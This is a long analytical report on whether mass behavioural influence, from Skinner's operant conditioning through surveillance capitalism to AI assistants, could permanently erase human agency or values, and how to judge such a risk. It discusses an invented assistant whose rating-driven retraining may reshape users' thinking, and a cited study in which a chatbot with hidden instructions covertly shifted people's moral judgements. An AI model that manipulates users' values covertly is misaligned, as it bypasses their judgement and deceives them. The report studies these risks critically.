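# Existential risk from mass behavioural influence: how to judge whether human agency and values could be permanently lost

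## What the fear is and where it comes from

Mass behavioural influence is any systematic shaping of the behaviour, opinions or values of whole populations. States practise it through schools and propaganda, companies through advertising, and digital platforms and AI systems through what they show people. Most of it is ordinary, and some is useful. But some writers fear an extreme case in which such influence leaves humanity alive but permanently destroys people's ability to judge and choose for themselves, or fixes their values so firmly that nobody can revise them.

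In this report, agency is the ability to form one's own judgements and aims and to act on them. Values are the lasting principles by which people judge what is good or right, so a liking for coffee or an opinion about one tax does not count. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A permanent loss of agency or values could therefore qualify even if humanity survived, and the best-known classifications of existential risks, by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, both include outcomes that people survive. Agency and values can also be lost separately. People might keep decent values but lose every means of acting on them, or they might choose freely among options that appeal to them only because someone else decided what they would value.

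The fear of mass behavioural influence took shape between the 1930s and the 1970s, largely in a dispute about behavioural conditioning, which means changing what people do by rewarding some of their actions and punishing others. The central figure was B. F. Skinner, a psychologist at Harvard.

### How operant conditioning works

Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) describes a demonstration with a hungry pigeon. An experimenter puts the pigeon in a quiet box with a food tray that opens electrically, and watches the height of its head against a scale on the far wall. The experimenter picks a height that the head seldom reaches and opens the tray whenever the head rises above it. The pigeon almost immediately starts lifting its head that high more often, and the experimenter then raises the required height. Within a minute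 or two the bird's posture has changed, and its head seldom drops below the original height.

Skinner called the behaviour an operant, because it operates on the environment, and the food a reinforcer. Operant conditioning is the resulting rise in how often the behaviour occurs. In the conditioning that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had studied, the experimenter pairs food with a signal regardless of what the animal does, whereas Skinner's pigeon got food only if it performed the behaviour.

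Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and he thought the only way to identify one was to try it. He considered it unreliable to ask people what rewards them, because they may never notice the connection between the reward and their behaviour. Conditioning can therefore work on people without their noticing. The reward can be food, but it can also be money, attention or approval, even just a smile or the words "That's right". Skinner called money, attention and approval generalized reinforcers. They work in almost any circumstances because people have learned to associate them with so many other rewards.

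The schedule of reward, meaning the rule that decides which responses pay, turned out to matter a great deal.

| Schedule | Rule | Skinner's findings | Human parallel he drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | A response pays once a set time has passed | Steady responding, later with a lull after each reward | Wages by time, though supervision does much of the work |
| Variable interval | The waiting time varies around an average | Two to three responses a second for as long as fifteen hours | Many kinds of social approval |
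| Fixed ratio | Every fiftieth response, say, pays | Very fast responding, with a lull after each reward | Piecework and sales commission |
| Variable ratio | The number of responses needed varies around an average | Up to five responses a second for many hours | Slot machines and roulette |

When rewards stop, conditioned behaviour fades, a process Skinner called extinction. It fades quickly if the experimenter had rewarded every response, and very slowly after some intermittent schedules. One pigeon responded more than 10,000 times after the rewards stopped. Skinner also found that pigeons still responded many times without reward when tested six years after their last one, about half a pigeon's normal life. So conditioned behaviour can long outlast the rewards that built it, but on Skinner's account it eventually fades if it keeps going unrewarded.

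Skinner also suggested that a gambling machine that paid out only when the customer was playing exceptionally fast would hold players better than a slot machine, though it would need more complicated equipment than casinos then had. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts from *About Behaviorism*, he attributes the persistence of scientists, inventors and artists to the same variable-ratio schedule that holds the gambler, so an unpredictable schedule is not in itself a sign of harm.

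### Skinner's case for designing a society

Skinner's premise was that everyone is already controlled. Parents, employers, churches and advertisers arrange rewards and punishments, mostly without testing the results. He argued that a reformer who refuses to take part frees no one, because other people's arrangements continue. According to *Skinner's Utopia*, a 1971 report in Time, he also reasoned that better technology would not remove the need to influence behaviour, because contraceptives, for example, limit population only if people use them. He concluded that a society should choose the behaviour it needs and build surroundings that reward it.

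Skinner put this into a novel, *Walden Two* (1948), about a planned community of that name. Its founder, Frazier, explains to visitors how the community trains children in self-control by the age of six. Children of three or four are given a lollipop coated in powdered sugar, so that even one lick will show, and may eat it later if they haven't licked it. They learn to put it out of sight and find something else to do. Older children come home hungry from a long walk and must stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they may joke or sing. Later they must stay silent, and later still a coin toss decides which half of the group eats and which half waits another five minutes. One visitor, a philosopher named Castle, calls this "sadistic tyranny". Frazier answers that the children hardly mind and grow up almost free of envy and rage, but he also says that control ultimately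 rests with society. Skinner includes doubts about Frazier's claims in the novel. The narrator, a psychologist, suspects that Frazier has never properly tested most of these practices and is relying on faith.

*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) made the same argument as nonfiction. According to EBSCO, it spent eighteen weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. Skinner now attacked the idea of freedom directly. He granted that it had helped people overthrow tyrants, but he argued that free will was an illusion and that making a fetish of freedom kept society from dealing with war, pollution and overpopulation.

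Time also reported practical successes. A youth centre in West Virginia gave young offenders points for reading or attending lectures, which they could exchange for better food or a private room. Skinner said the share who returned after release fell from 85% to 25%. An air-freight company had supervisors compliment packers who chose the right boxes, and saved $600,000 in a year. Time gave no comparison group for either figure. In both cases, a supervisor could watch the behaviour and control the reward, which nobody could then do for a whole population.

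The psychologist Albert Bandura thought control on Skinner's scale impossible, and pointed to the many American prisoners whom the North Koreans had failed to brainwash. His Stanford colleague Ernest Hilgard thought it possible in theory but unlikely in practice, because too many bright people would refuse to go along. Skinner's former students Keller and Marian Breland found that animals they had trained by reward drifted back towards instinctive behaviour, and called this "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory".

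Skinner recognised the danger of misuse. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation edition of the textbook, in a chapter on who should hold the power to control, he concedes that a science of behaviour does not determine who will use it. One remedy he considered was to spread control among many agencies that are unlikely to combine. Cigarette companies, for instance, spend much of their advertising money cancelling out one another's efforts. Spreading control also limits the damage from error, since a single mistake can destroy a culture run from one centre. He also hoped rulers would realise that a stupefied population makes for a weak state, though he admitted this might look like wishful thinking.

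### The warnings of Huxley and Lewis

The two most influential warnings against a conditioned society appeared before *Walden Two*. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world state grows children in bottles and conditions them for the rank they will occupy. Nurses use loud noises and electric shocks to make lower-caste infants dread books and flowers, and recorded voices repeat moral slogans to sleeping children. The method is closer to Pavlov's than to Skinner's. Hardly anyone in the novel is unhappy, and Huxley's warning is that a population that likes its condition has no motive to change it. According to *Introduction to B. F. Skinner*, a study guide, many early readers of *Walden Two* could not tell Skinner's good society from Huxley's bad one.

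C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, turned the worry into an argument in *The Abolition of Man*, lectures he gave and published in 1943. He argues that what people call man's power over nature is always a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument. An aeroplane, for example, can be used to carry people or to bomb them. Lewis says the same is true between generations. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would have less power than that generation, however good their machines, because it would have decided in advance how they would use those machines.

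Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought that the planners of the future, whom he called the Conditioners, would differ from them in two ways. First, they would have a powerful state and an effective science, whereas earlier schemes had failed because real mothers, nurses and children resisted them. Second, they would stand outside the morality they taught. Older teachers were bound by the standards they passed on, a common core of traditional morality that Lewis called the *Tao*. The Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience to produce, so they could not appeal to conscience in making that decision and would have only their own impulses to guide them. The people they made might be quite content, but Lewis held that they would be "artefacts" and no longer human beings in the full sense.

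Skinner's textbook offers something like a reply. He wrote that "You ought to take an umbrella" means only that you like to stay dry, that an umbrella keeps you dry, and that rain is coming. In his view, the final test of a whole culture is survival, and nobody has to choose that test because the cultures that fail it disappear. He admitted that survival can conflict with happiness and freedom, and that a group might survive only if many of its members submitted to slavery. Lewis had already asked why the Conditioners should care about preserving the species once they regarded that concern as one more feeling they could switch on or off. Skinner's answer is in effect that they need no reason, which is the very outcome Lewis considered disastrous.

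Both men expected conditioning to become very powerful, but they disagreed more about what that would mean. Lewis gave no evidence for this expectation and did not need to, because his conclusion is only about what planners will have done if they ever acquire such a technique. Bandura's objection therefore does not refute Lewis's reasoning, but it does make his conclusion much less urgent.

### The return of the worry with digital platforms

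Interest in designed societies faded after the 1970s. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, revived the subject in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Surveillance capitalism is her name for business that collects data on people's behaviour, predicts what they will do next, and profits from steering them, for example through feeds that rank posts by how much attention they hold. According to Hafermalz's summary in *Book Review*, advertisers and workplace analysts aim to use personal data to determine behaviour, and Zuboff calls the ideology behind this "instrumentarian".

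Zuboff studied with Skinner at Harvard, as Lucas notes in *The Surveillance Business*. She sees Skinner's programme at work again in *Social Physics* (2014) by Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Pentland proposed using data from phones and payment cards to measure how ideas and habits spread through groups, and using that knowledge to help groups work better. Zuboff, a hostile critic of Pentland, argues that he shares Skinner's confidence that experts may impose their plan on everyone else. In her view, Facebook's experiments in spreading moods among its users show such methods already in operation. *Behavioral Modification Theorists* (2019) reproduces part of her account in blog extracts.

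The comparison with Skinner is partly apt, whatever one thinks of Pentland. A phone provides two things that Skinner had in his laboratory but that the wider world lacked in 1953: a continuous record of what each individual does and a way to deliver a consequence immediately. These two things don't settle whether phones can control people. In a critical review, Breckenridge (2020) identifies the unnoticed return of Skinner's psychology as the core of Zuboff's book and finds many of the book's claims overblown.

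Zuboff's fear also differs from Huxley's and Lewis's. She contrasts a totalitarian state, which wants its subjects to believe, with surveillance capitalism, which is designed only to produce outward behaviour, whatever people believe (see boundary 2). That would threaten agency first and might not threaten values at all. Nor does she think the outcome is fixed, because the system is an economic creation that democracies can revise or even outlaw (Zuboff, 2019, *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*).

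### The argument in five claims

In the assistant example, an invented case, one company runs an AI assistant that talks every day with a billion adults about their work, health, quarrels and politics. Users rate its answers, and the company regularly retrains it on those ratings so that it gives more of the answers people approve of. Nobody at the company wants to change anyone's values, but conditioning could still run in both directions. The ratings reinforce the assistant's ways of answering, while its agreement and praise may reinforce its users' ways of thinking. Skinner noticed the same loop in the laboratory. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts from *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* include his reminder that the pigeon also exerts control over the scientist. He expected rivalry to cancel such influence out, but there is less rivalry when a single assistant serves a billion people.

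To get from a case like this to an existential risk, someone has to defend five claims.

1. **Loss.** A permanent loss of agency or values would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived.
2. **Damage.** The change would be damage, and not the ordinary moral change that happens in every society.
3. **Driver.** Something, whether a government's aims, a company's incentives or the way an AI system learns, would push the influence that far.
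4. **Strength.** The influence would be strong enough to work on whole populations, including the people who resist it.
5. **Permanence.** Nobody could undo the result, and it would not wear off.

The argument needs all five. If the assistant made a billion people more credulous for twenty years and they then recovered, the harm would be great but not existential. If it used good arguments to persuade them to treat animals better, the change might be permanent without being harmful. None of the writers above defends all five. Lewis argues that something would be lost, but assumes the influence would be strong enough to cause the loss. Zuboff identifies a driver but expects that law can reverse its effects. Bandura denied that the influence was that strong, and Skinner denied that there was any autonomous person to lose.

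The argument depends on all five claims, which also limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about 17%. The claims about loss and damage are partly moral judgements, so percentages fit them awkwardly, but the limit still applies. Someone who gives permanence a 2% chance, even if everything else is true, cannot give the whole argument more than 2%.

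## Deciding what would count as extinction, physical or moral

Suppose the assistant in the example has been running for a century. Everyone is alive, comfortable and fairly cheerful, but nobody can reach a moral judgement that the assistant did not supply. Whether this is extinction depends on what humanity must keep to survive. An assessor has to settle that before estimating anything, because it determines which outcomes count as catastrophes.

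Physical extinction is the death of every human being. Moral extinction means that humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to form, revise and act on moral values. Permanently losing any one of these abilities would be enough. "Moral extinction" is a convenient label, since writers use several names for the idea and don't all mean the same thing.

### Where Bostrom and Ord place it

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which describes such a risk as global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. Terminal outcomes are not always fatal. For a single person, Bostrom's examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. The last two are fair parallels to a loss of agency, since brain injury can remove the ability to judge and prison can remove the ability to act on one's judgement. Bostrom contrasts terminal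 harms with endurable ones. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

He sorted existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the classes involve "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings whose technology has greatly enhanced their minds, bodies and lifespans. In 2013 he replaced the scheme with a plainer one in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The two schemes do not match exactly, so the last column below gives only the nearest fit.

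| Class in 2002 | What happens | Example nearest to moral extinction | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | None | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | *Brave New World* | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but achieves only a sliver of the possible good | A repressive world regime | Flawed realisation |
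| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what people value | Evolution erodes core values | Flawed realisation or subsequent ruination |

Bostrom classes Huxley's novel as a crunch because its world government stops technological progress, not because it conditions its citizens. He mentions mind control only as one way such a government might protect itself from revolt.

The 2013 version depends even more on technology. It divides outcomes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Under permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches it. Under flawed realisation, humanity reaches it but achieves only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can put this right. Under subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

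This makes Bostrom's classes awkward for judging mass influence. They can include moral extinction, but none is specific to it. If the assistant left people unable to question their values while their laboratories kept advancing, the outcome would not be stagnation, and it would count as an existential catastrophe only if someone judged the resulting world dismally flawed. A free society that debated the matter and chose to stop permanently at today's technology would count as stagnation, even though every member had kept their agency.

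In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In the third, civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, he gave the example of "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and confines everyone to extremely narrow lives.

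Ord then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), explains the three kinds with examples:

- Nobody wants an **undesired dystopia**. In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none can safely be the first to stop.
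- Some people want an **enforced dystopia** and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.
- Most of the inhabitants want a **desired dystopia**. The entry's example is a rich, busy world of machine minds that have no conscious experience, so that nobody is there to benefit, however firmly the inhabitants might insist otherwise.

For mass influence, the useful way to distinguish dystopias is by which ability people have lost. Alexander's citizens can judge their situation well but cannot act together. Most subjects of an enforced dystopia could also still recognise a better arrangement if the police disappeared, though Orwell's hero ends up loving the dictator. In a desired dystopia, people would not take a chance to change things even if they had one. *Brave New World* seems to belong here, however Bostrom classifies it.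 An assessor who looked for misery or dissent might detect the first two kinds but would miss the third.

### What humanity has to keep

On the simplest view, which is biological, humanity survives as long as any member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns tests this view against several hypothetical cases.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species survives, but Finneron-Burns doubts that this would reassure anyone who worries about existential risk. In the Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. In a variant closer to the assistant example, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. Complex language, art and science end in both versions. In Hell on Earth, every human being leads a wretched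 life, perhaps because of climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. In the last case, people have transferred their minds to computers, or AI has become conscious, and the machines continue science, culture and friendship after the last human body is gone.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity means "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and that it has therefore ended in all four cases. Bostrom would judge some of them differently.

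| Case | Does the species survive? | Finneron-Burns | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Yes | Humanity has ended | A catastrophe unless someone reverses it |
| Stupid Virus | Yes | Humanity has ended | Permanent stagnation, if people never recover |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Humanity has ended | Stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on technology |
| Machines replace people | No | Humanity has ended | Possibly desirable, but a catastrophe if the machines lack consciousness |

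The last row shows the real disagreement. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, because he sees no reason why the boundaries of a biological species should match what is worth valuing. He thinks permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might itself be a catastrophe. Ord, as Finneron-Burns quotes him, would also count any new kind of moral agent as part of humanity. To defend the importance of human bodies, she draws on a distinction by the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe which beings make discoveries and write music, but it can matter to human beings that their own kind does.

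Huxley and Lewis feared something somewhat different from any of these cases. The Stupid Virus removes reason altogether, whereas conditioned people might still design bridges, write songs and enjoy their lives, and fail only to question what they had learned to approve of. Finneron-Burns's definition does not settle this case. Such people would have human bodies and a culture and would reason well about most things, but whether they flourished would depend on whether contentment is enough.

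Johann Frick, another philosopher, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its usefulness. Finneron-Burns quotes his list of what makes humanity special, which includes language, rational thought, art, science, a sense of history and "sensitivity to moral reasons". Conditioned people could lose that last ability and keep everything else on the list. Ord puts more weight on it than Frick does. He told Fitch that he concentrates on humans because they alone on Earth can respond to moral argument and work out what would be best for every species. If people lost that ability, Ord would lose his main reason for singling them out, even if they stayed healthy and clever.

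Frick also imagines generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of their predecessors. He says the species would survive, but much of what people mean by humanity would not. More broadly, he thinks valuing humanity gives people reason to keep it flourishing, but no reason simply to create more people. Finneron-Burns thinks this overlooks that people die. You can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another, but you can preserve a forest only by planting new trees. Moral judgement is like the forest because every generation has to acquire it again, so an influence that reached children could end it without changing any adult's mind.

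If we stretch the word "humanity" as far as Finneron-Burns does, and say that people in Hell on Earth are no longer humanity, it becomes easier to overlook that they are still people who need help, and that some might yet get out. Lewis took a similar risk when he called conditioned people "artefacts". It seems safer to say that the species has survived and to describe separately what it has lost.

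A well-known slogan distinguishes the two losses as the death of humanity and "the death of our humanity". It comes from a group that writes as David J. Temple, a pseudonym used at the Center for World Philosophy and Religion. The group is mainly Marc Gafni and Zak Stein, who co-founded and lead the centre, and Ken Wilber joined them for *First Principles and First Values* (2024). The second half of the slogan also appears in the subtitle of Gafni's own book, *The Existential Risk of Technology* (2025).

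In the introduction to *First Principles & First Values*, Temple traces existential risk to failed worldviews as well as to failures of politics, economics and technology. Temple argues that modern culture mistakes value for a human invention, and warns that "the end of life as we know it" will probably come within two generations unless the view that value is part of the fabric of the universe becomes dominant. The introduction offers little support for that forecast and leaves the full arguments to later volumes. An assessor can use Temple's phrase without accepting the metaphysics, since someone who thinks people invent their values can still object to people losing the ability to change them. The remedy is also a little awkward, because making one theory of value dominant in "the source code of culture itself" would be mass influence on values, although Temple denies any wish to make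 everyone alike.

### Two meanings of "existential"

One objection is that all of this depends on an ambiguity in the word "existential", which can refer to whether humanity exists or to what human existence is like, as in existentialist philosophy. Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, used the second meaning in his 2023 Scientific American article *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, which argues that humanity will survive but human life will be poorer. Eisikovits argues that as people let algorithms judge whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, they will get worse at making these judgements themselves. Recommendation engines also leave less room for chance discoveries, and chatbots may deprive teachers of the written assignments they use to teach critical thinking.

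Eisikovits presents this as an alternative to fears of catastrophe, which he considers overblown, partly because AI could only carry out specific tasks when he wrote. That is no longer true, but his argument about judgement does not depend on it. The essay describes how the decline might happen but does not measure it.

The objection holds against anyone who claims that the losses Eisikovits describes matter as much as human extinction. A generation that can't choose a film without help has lost something, but its grandchildren may learn again. If nearly everyone permanently lost the ability to judge moral questions, however, the change would meet Bostrom's definition as well as Eisikovits's. Both writers quote Eliot's "whimper", but Bostrom uses it for an irrevocable loss, and Eisikovits never says that the losses he describes are irrevocable. Anyone who claims that they meet Bostrom's definition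 has to show that they are both drastic and permanent.

### Whose values decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of their own field. They argue that the field's leading definitions of existential risk contain moral views that most people do not share. Bostrom's technological standard, for instance, puts near-term extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would find it bizarre to call both of these worst-case outcomes.

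Ord's definition looks more neutral because it refers only to humanity's "potential". He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what to do with its future, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that this gets the order wrong. "We must define what is morally valuable to identify what is dystopian", they write, and people need to know now which dystopias to avoid.

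The EA Forum entry shows how far the disagreement can go. In its example, everyone alive has the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, and this lasts forever. Most people would see that as a triumph, but a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total of happiness, might see it as a dystopia because a world designed for happiness could contain far more of it.

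Bostrom largely concedes the point, saying that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination involve value judgements and that existential risk is therefore partly an evaluative idea. But another of his arguments suits moral extinction better than his classes of existential risk do. He says that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and that if they are, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise value and act on it, and avoid corrupting their values. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismal.

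This lets an assessor condemn moral extinction without first deciding which values are right. A socialist, a libertarian and a Buddhist disagree about what a good society is, but each has reason to want mistakes, including their own, to remain correctable. Ord's Long Reflection also depends on people being able to revise their values.

The standard assumes less than a full theory of the good, but it is not neutral. Someone certain that one doctrine is true might welcome a world in which nobody could ever abandon it, and would see the permanent ability to revise it as a permanent risk of error. The standard also leaves open how much loss would be enough. Cremer and Kemp complain that nobody has specified how severe the destruction of potential must be, or how likely it must be to last. Likewise, nobody has said what share of humanity would have to lose its moral judgement, or how completely.

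They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and keeping the study of extinction separate from debates about which societies are good. This separation is useful in practice because journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. A single figure that combined moral and physical extinction would cause the same confusion, so an assessor should report the two separately and state the moral assumptions behind the estimate of moral extinction.

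### Whether it would be as bad as everyone dying

Bostrom calls existential catastrophes that humanity survives "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they could waste the many future lives that extinction would prevent. If the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, that alone would allow at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length.

The obvious objection is that survivors, unlike the dead, may recover. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could continue a history that has barely begun. The same reasoning applies to moral judgement. If conditioning reached 99% of today's population, about 80 million people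 could still question it and teach their children to do the same.

By definition, nobody recovers from moral extinction. But the definition cannot tell an assessor whether a particular loss is permanent, and so the objection comes back as doubt about the facts. A little arithmetic shows how much that doubt matters. Let V be the value of the future that humanity would otherwise have, and count extinction as the loss of all of it. Suppose that a conditioned world would achieve a fraction r of V if it lasted, and that there is a probability q that people would recover fully. Ignoring the cost of the delay, the expected loss is

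(1 − q) × (1 − r) × V.

If r is 0.2 and q, the probability of recovery, is 0.5, the expected loss is 40% of the loss from extinction. If q is 0.95, it falls to 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest chance of recovery reduces the expected loss only modestly, while near-certain recovery removes most of it. Bostrom observes that the longer a static society would have to last, the more likely something is to disrupt it, which gives some reason to think q is high.

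The value of r is a moral question, and theories of value answer it differently. In Hell on Earth it could be negative, which would make survival worse than extinction. Someone who counts only pleasure might put r close to 1 for *Brave New World*, or even above 1. Parfit describes people who care most about the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress. They might find that a conditioned world kept the achievements in science and art but lost moral progress.

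Some philosophers reject the calculation because it counts people who may never exist. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* separates "further-loss" views, on which extinction is bad partly because of what it prevents, from "equivalence" views, on which it is only as bad as the process of dying out. It also covers "pro-extinctionist" views, which favour an end to humanity. On an equivalence view, killing eight billion people would be an enormous evil, while gentle, painless conditioning might seem minor by comparison.

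Even an equivalence view leaves more room for concern than that. Moral extinction, unlike physical extinction, leaves generations of later people who could be worse off. A child whom others have conditioned could have had a different upbringing, and so is a victim in the ordinary sense, even to someone who thinks nobody is harmed by never being born. The people alive when the conditioning began would also have a complaint, unless they had agreed to it.

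### A dystopia that people accept

Effective altruists discussed that proviso in 2020, after Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, called social media algorithms an existential threat in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Grimes (2020) opened a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?* Pablo Stafforini replied that many of the harms in the film were terrible but did not appear to amount to an existential catastrophe, and asked for a concrete mechanism. Grimes pointed to the speed at which disinformation spreads. Fast-spreading disinformation threatens democratic debate, but it falls well short of a mechanism for permanent loss. Stefan Schubert linked to studies that found fake news and echo chambers to be smaller problems than many people assume.

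James Banks suggested that algorithms might be part of a process that leads people to "consent" to becoming "lesser forms of themselves". People who were easy to satisfy would use fewer resources and cause less political trouble, which would suit whoever controlled the AI. At the extreme they would be blobs of pleasure, but Banks thought it more likely that they would live in a pleasant virtual dream world, without depth and without the ability to want anything else. Banks was unsure whether this would technically be an existential risk, but argued that part of humanity's potential is what people themselves could become.

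Banks gave two reasons to doubt the consent. First, scam victims hand over their money without being threatened with violence, and the police may tell them they did so of their own free will. Second, most people who adopt a new technology haven't really decided in its favour. Enthusiasts choose it and some people refuse it, but the large group in between goes along with whatever seems to be becoming normal.

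The comparison with a scam shows that willingness is not enough, but a scam victim eventually discovers the loss and regrets taking part. In a lasting dystopia nobody would ever find out, so an observer could learn very little from people's contentment. The assistant's approval ratings have the same weakness, since they would be high whether it served people well or had taught them to approve.

On the other hand, an observer who is free to ignore consent can call any popular change a scam. Banks comes close to this by calling civilisation partly a regress because fewer people can grow their own food, though most people seem happy with that loss. Banks more convincingly proposes, as a safeguard, that whoever holds power should try to maximise each person's ability to make their own decisions. On that approach, people's satisfaction with the assistant would matter less than whether they could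 still compare it with alternatives, change their minds and give it up.

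## Telling damage to values from ordinary moral change

In 1750 slavery was legal and respectable in much of the world, and hardly anyone defends it now. Large-scale influence helped change this. British abolitionists printed a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, organised petitions and urged people to give up West Indian sugar. Ending slavery in the United States took a war. The turn against slavery was a large, deliberate and lasting change in people's values, so an assessor needs other criteria to distinguish damage from ordinary moral change.

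Values also change without any campaign. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that values differ between generations, partly because of how secure people felt when they were young. Schools set out to teach fairness and tolerance, and most parents want them to. Kanwal and Tran divide what people want into four layers, from lowest to highest: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. A preference shift happens when a system meant to serve a person's wants changes those wants, and it may affect only the lower layers.

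The three main tests for damage are based on how the change came about (the process test), whether people approve of it on reflection (the endorsement test), and whether they could still change their minds later (the revision test).

A small experiment provides a real case to try them on. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above five and raise those below it. They discussed four others with a chatbot that avoided morality. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among the 47 people who returned two weeks later fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after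 the conversation, and was 6.8 when they returned. Where it argued for strictness, in a group of 26, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot barely changed.

The persuasive chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, or in a random direction when a rating was exactly five. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which could explain some of the shift. The stability of the comparison ratings does not rule this out, because they averaged close to the middle from the start, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do. A rating of one manager's nepotism also falls short of the lasting principle that the paper's title suggests.

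### How the change came about

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, collect reasons why influence may be wrong. The letters stand for secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Exogeneity covers influence that serves someone else's interests or gives one group power over another. The framework treats influence as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrong, and it lists five ways in which influence can reduce agency:

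- It removes options, as a self-driving car might by refusing to take a certain route.
- It attaches costs or offers to options, such as a threat of violence or a loss of status among friends.
- It happens without informed consent, which is plausibly what separates forced labour from hard exercise.
- It bypasses reason, for example through repetition, group pressure or fear.
- It is hard to resist, as flattery and seduction can be.

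None of these is always wrong. For example, a salary is a conditional offer, and someone who follows a recipe gives up a little agency to cook a better dinner.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of engaging it, but the exact definition is disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible definitions by four ingredients: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as part of a plan to reach some objective, and not as an accident. Covertness is how unaware people are of the attempt to change them.

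Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. If people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion when people accept it and coercion when they do not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is only a proxy and sometimes misleads. An experiment that Teng and colleagues cite suggests how, because a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. Those people knew about the influence and presumably had not agreed to it, so by Carroll and colleagues' definitions it would be coercion, but that term doesn't fit help with an essay well.

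Harm is harder to judge than the other three. On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, so an assessor has to guess how they would have turned out. The assessor can't just compare them with their earlier selves, because people change anyway, often for the better. A comparison with who they would have become without a recommender system depends on what they would have used instead, which might be a rival's product or nothing. They might also have become more polarised without any recommender system. Some researchers avoid the question of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn.

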